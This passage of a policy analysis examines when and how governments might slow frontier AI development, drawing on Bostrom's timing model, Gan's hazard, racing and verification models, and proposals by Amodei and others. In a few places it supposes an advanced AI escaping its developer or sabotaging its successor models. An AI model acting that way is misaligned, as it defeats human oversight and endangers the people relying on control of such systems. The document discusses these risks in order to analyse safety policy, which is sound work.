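Triggers can go out of date as quickly as other rules. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of its passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set such definitions, because it can revise them faster than a legislature can. But this flexibility would leave small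 companies less certain about whether the rules will cover them. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would not affect them.

A mandatory review could require the regulator to reconsider its measures every six months, and sooner if the best models come close to the maximum score on a test. As Kinniment and colleagues warn, the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, so a trigger that works in 2027 may provide very little information by 2028.

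Expiry dates suit restrictions better than inspection powers. A restriction could end after six months unless the regulator produced fresh evidence for it, which would limit the damage from a false alarm. But suppose Congress passed an inspection power in January 2027 that expired at the end of 2029. Under the first section's hypothetical forecast, there is a 56% chance that takeoff would not have begun by then. A divided Congress might let the power lapse just before the government needed it. Requiring Congress to vote on repeal would be safer for inspection powers, because they would survive if Congress did nothing.

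### Abuse, gaming and delay

Officials may use a new power simply because they have it. Winter and Bullock accept that they can't rule this out, but say elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They also think the Department of War appears to have abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. Chan and colleagues give another example, in which a government slows research at every company except one it favours. These risks are strong reasons to write narrow powers that apply equally to every company above a threshold. The case for denying inspectors access is weaker, because a government that knows little about AI may use much broader emergency powers in a crisis.

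Companies could also capture the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that when rules cover only the richest laboratories, those laboratories end up writing them and keep competitors out. According to Freedom Bunker, he was responding to Amodei's proposed legal limits on AI that builds its successors, which the next section discusses. His argument also applies to triggers, because only a few companies have the data needed to choose a threshold, so they will have a lot of influence over where it is set. Independent evaluators with their own access would reduce that advantage.

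A company that wanted to avoid a trigger could delay testing a new model, choose benchmarks on which the model had improved less, or classify AI's work as routine engineering instead of research. Regulators could make this harder by using several measures and choosing some of the tests themselves. They could also interview staff privately, which is another reason to protect whistleblowers.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments may prepare instead of acting. Winter and Bullock want them to regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but Anthropic's case suggests that it may not become clear in time. In November, well-informed people with access to internal data still disagreed about July's models. Officials can also leave a power unused, as the Commerce Department did for about a year in the Megaspeed case. To guard against this, a legislature could make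 inspections start automatically when the lower trigger is met, and give officials 30 days after the higher one is met to either impose the stricter duties or explain publicly why they had not.

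## When to slow development down

Governments can choose when to slow AI development separately from when to pass rules. For example, Congress could in 2027 give a regulator the power to stop training runs, and the regulator might not use it until 2029. Companies could also slow down now without any law. The best time to slow down depends on how dangerous each stage of development is, how much safety research can achieve in the extra time, and what rivals do meanwhile.

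### The cost of waiting

Even if delay makes AI safer, people whom advanced AI might have saved will die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 if they survive its launch, because it would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

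Developers can also launch later, after more safety work. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. On these assumptions, life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
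|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress can be a reason to launch sooner, because waiting then costs lives and buys little safety.

Bostrom advises moving quickly and then pausing because he also assumes that safety work goes fastest just after advanced AI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In one of his scenarios, risk falls by 5% a year for the five years before that point. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, before slowing again. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause before launch is 1.3 years. Developers who could skip the first five years should do so and still pause for 1.3 years. If the risk starts at 80%, they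 should take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 years.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that these results consider only the interests of people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction. The results also depend on death rates before launch. If ordinary medicine had already cut them to the post-launch level, the 1.3-year pause would lengthen to 6.3 years.

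A more serious problem with applying this model to takeoff is that it assumes catastrophe can happen only at launch. Bostrom does consider a higher death rate during the pause, but in his model a finished system waiting in the laboratory adds no takeover risk. During a real takeoff, the dangerous system might already be doing research inside the company. If it could escape or sabotage its successor, the pause before launch would be dangerous too.

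In a related 2024 model by Charles Jones, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

When to stop AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. In a simplified example, AI raises incomes by 8% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people now value a year of life at five times a year's income. A planner who cares only about how people live after the AI stops should stop it once a year of life is worth eight times a year's income (8% divided by 1%). If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, that takes 37.5 years, with a 31% risk of extinction along the way. If extra income loses its value faster, so that wellbeing depends on −1/income, it takes five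 years, with a 5% risk. Jones finds that the planner can tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces death rates, because people then live longer as well as earning more, which is also why Bostrom's limits are high.

### When nobody knows how well safety research works

Bostrom's formula requires knowing the rate of safety progress. In the work on risk ceilings mentioned earlier, Gan considers a regulator who doesn't know this rate but must make two promises. The first is to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling, about 1.6% for each of three companies. The second is that no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival overtake.

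Gan borrows the AI Futures Project's example of a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's version, half of the gain in capability and three quarters of the risk come in the last three months. The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

where F is capability and S is accumulated safety knowledge. The first term, h, is the danger of having a model of that capability at all, and the second is the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause removes only the second danger, but S keeps growing, which reduces both.

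Without safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so S has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. A company that puts all its computing power into safety research adds 0.236 to S each month, so it needs at least 17.2 months. Under the promises, it has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can satisfy both promises.

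In one policy that comes close to that limit, the company spends 12 months only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as many chips, so capability research needs only an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at exactly 69% it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

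#### Which month to pause in

Gan also calculates what an extra month of delay is worth at each stage of takeoff. If the company then continues along the same path, the month reduces total hazard by approximately

v = mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the hazard from the current model while the company waits. At the start, with the usual amount of safety research, v is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. By month 16 it is negative, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the risk is still ahead.

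A later pause might still be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if lessons from weak models stop applying to strong ones. The table shows the best time to start a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability research budget to safety.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk if it starts in the best month |
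|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Even when both assumptions favour waiting, the better start date reduces the risk by only three percentage points. Missing the right moment could increase it by much more. But "early" in the table means once companies have an Automated Coder, so the table doesn't show whether they should pause before then.

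### Early or late

People who want to slow down early doubt that anyone will recognise the right moment later. METR took 113 days to publish its judgement of Anthropic's July models, and in Gan's scenario the more dangerous half of takeoff is over in less time than that. A late pause may also come after people have lost control, and stopping new training runs would not recapture a model that had already escaped.

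The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that extra time late in takeoff is worth more than extra time early on, because more capable AI can help with safety research and may have faults that weaker models don't show. An early pause also uses up political support and the lead over rivals. If a government can persuade companies to stop for a year only once, and does so in 2027, it can't stop them again during a takeoff in 2031.

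A pause also achieves less than its length suggests if companies keep buying chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. The table shows what Gan's equations imply if a company stops capability research for 12 months and then goes back to spending half of its computing power on it.

| When the 12-month pause starts | Month in which Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives | Time for the second half of the capability gain |
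|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 | 2.9 months |
| At the Automated Coder | 23 | 2.1 months |
| Halfway through the capability gain (month 15) | 29 | 1.5 months |

The early pause delays the end of takeoff by only five months. The late pause delays it by almost eleven, but afterwards the company gets through the most dangerous stretch in about half the time. In both cases, a government would have to keep limiting research after the pause or limit the growth in chips.

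Whether to slow development early or late depends on forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated and how fast takeoff will be. Slowing early makes more sense for someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher within a year or so, or a takeoff of only a few months. Slowing late works only if takeoff is gradual enough for regulators to follow and people are still in control when safety research becomes most productive. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, has good reason to save a pause for later, but the AI Futures Project does not after its November update. Governments that are unsure could build the technical and legal means for an international halt now and decide later when to use them.

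### Competition between companies

Companies may race even when all of them would benefit from slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each choose how much computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at one ruins them all, but arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each company will accept another month of delay only if it reduces total hazard by at least

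N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). With three companies, the total is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule bound all three, they would jointly accept a month of delay that reduced hazard by 0.25%, because none of them could gain a head start.

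In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The companies' best common rule lengthens it to 69 months and reduces the risk to 6%. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk is still 47%.

The model shows why restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for all of them. When one company slows down, the others slow down only partly, and companies would be tempted to break a promise to go at the common pace. The model can't show that competition explains how fast real companies move, because Gan chose κ so that the racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research.

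Gan also applies the model to September's White House accord, whose signatories include Nvidia. The accord's audits don't limit speed, so each company still gains as much from going faster. They could still help if they led to more safety work. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would respond by racing harder.

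### Rival countries and verification

A country that slows down alone has to worry about being overtaken. It has somewhat longer than its lead suggests, because the country behind learns partly by copying and has less to copy as it gets closer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the time to catch up with a leader that has stopped as

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the capability gap, a is the follower's own research speed, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. The formula treats research speed as constant. In Gan's full example, which lets it rise, a follower six months behind needs 12 months.

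If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same but their computing power keeps growing, so a follower that secretly restarted would catch up faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to discover cheating before it is too late for the other country to respond.

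Cheating doesn't pay if inspectors would detect it at a monthly rate of at least

m = ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

Here w is the time available to respond, and T, C and R are the values to a country of cheating successfully, cooperating and racing. Gan sets these values at 3.2, 2.5 and 1, so ξ is 0.383. In the example, inspections are costly enough that the countries would rather race than pay for a rate above 0.056 a month, so they need at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, to respond. After month 18.9 of the pause, they have less time than that.

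| Change to the example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Cooperation fails from the start |

The values of T, C and R are invented, and the test for deterrence is lenient because it requires only that cheating be no better than cooperating on average. At the minimum rate, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. Few governments would sign an agreement that a rival could break with a 68% chance of success.

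An even more important assumption is whether the first country to complete takeoff can then remove the danger from the other's AI. If it can, a two-year joint pause reduces the risk of catastrophe to 7%. If it can't, the risk with a pause is 79%, compared with 80% when both countries race.

Inspectors would also need something they can check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how to locate computing power, confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and check that reported model evaluations are genuine. It uses limits on training computation as a stand-in for better safety standards, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to base a treaty on it. Such an agreement could miss algorithmic improvements made through small experiments, which would also shorten the time needed to cheat.

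### The proposals

In August 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. Several detailed proposals have followed, and they differ widely on when to slow development down.

| Proposal | When to slow down | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A* | From 2035, after a US–China agreement in 2029 | Until 2040 |
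| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | As soon as the government chooses | Until development is safe enough, under one of four rules |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Before models reach critical capabilities | "An extra year or two" |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Immediately | Until an international agreement replaces the pause |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Immediately | Until alignment and security are much better |
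| Amodei, November 2026 | After Anthropic trains each model that advances the frontier | 14 days before the model can help to build its successors |

The pause in *Plan A* would last about three times as long as the agreement in Gan's basic example, so it would need much cheaper inspections, faster responses or a limit on chips.

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a slowdown today with little preparation. Its August proposal starts with the simplest rule, a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The government could then replace the pause with minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave 5% for improving models. Or it could let companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old. The age limit would have less effect at first than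 later, so it fits the case for slowing late better than fixed shares do. It would also delay the point at which AI could sabotage its successors.

The last option is a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. The group considers this the best rule but the hardest to run well, because the estimates are subjective and a hostile government could use them to punish a company. The limit is also not very strict, since three companies each at 1% a month would together reach a 40% risk after about 17 months.

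In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capability gains had to slow so that risk prevention could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his new position. Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but take longer over safety. He also wanted to keep China behind by tightening limits on chip exports and better protecting models from theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

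The 14-day wait comes from Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. He called it a first small step towards a speed limit. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found it almost absurdly inadequate. Even if takeoff were six model generations away, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total 84 days, far short of the year or two Amodei had asked for.

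Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the US lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If talks fail, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

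Gan's model shows how much of this disagreement could come from different views of how productive safety research is. In the model, companies wait two years at the start of takeoff while doing their usual amount of safety research, then follow the original path. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 18% if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, but only to about 69% if it is a tenth as productive. The value of Amodei's year or two could therefore depend heavily on that productivity.

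### The opponents

Others want to slow down only if a specific danger appears. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, stresses that slowing AI development could slow economic growth and delay cures for diseases. It proposes identifying which kinds of automated research are dangerous and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, policy would encourage it to move people and computing power to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely. This approach avoids slowing down unnecessarily, but it works only if the thresholds trigger a response in time.

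Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". This objection is stronger against a long pause than a short one. In Gan's example, a leader six months ahead could stop for almost a year before the follower caught up. A slowdown of several years would need China's cooperation.

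China has so far treated the idea with suspicion. Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times calling Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and preserve American dominance. That reading is plausible because Amodei wants to keep China behind. American negotiators who wanted a joint slowdown might therefore have to offer to relax some of the chip controls that Amodei wants to tighten. Relaxing them would shorten the lead that makes it possible for the United States to pause alone.
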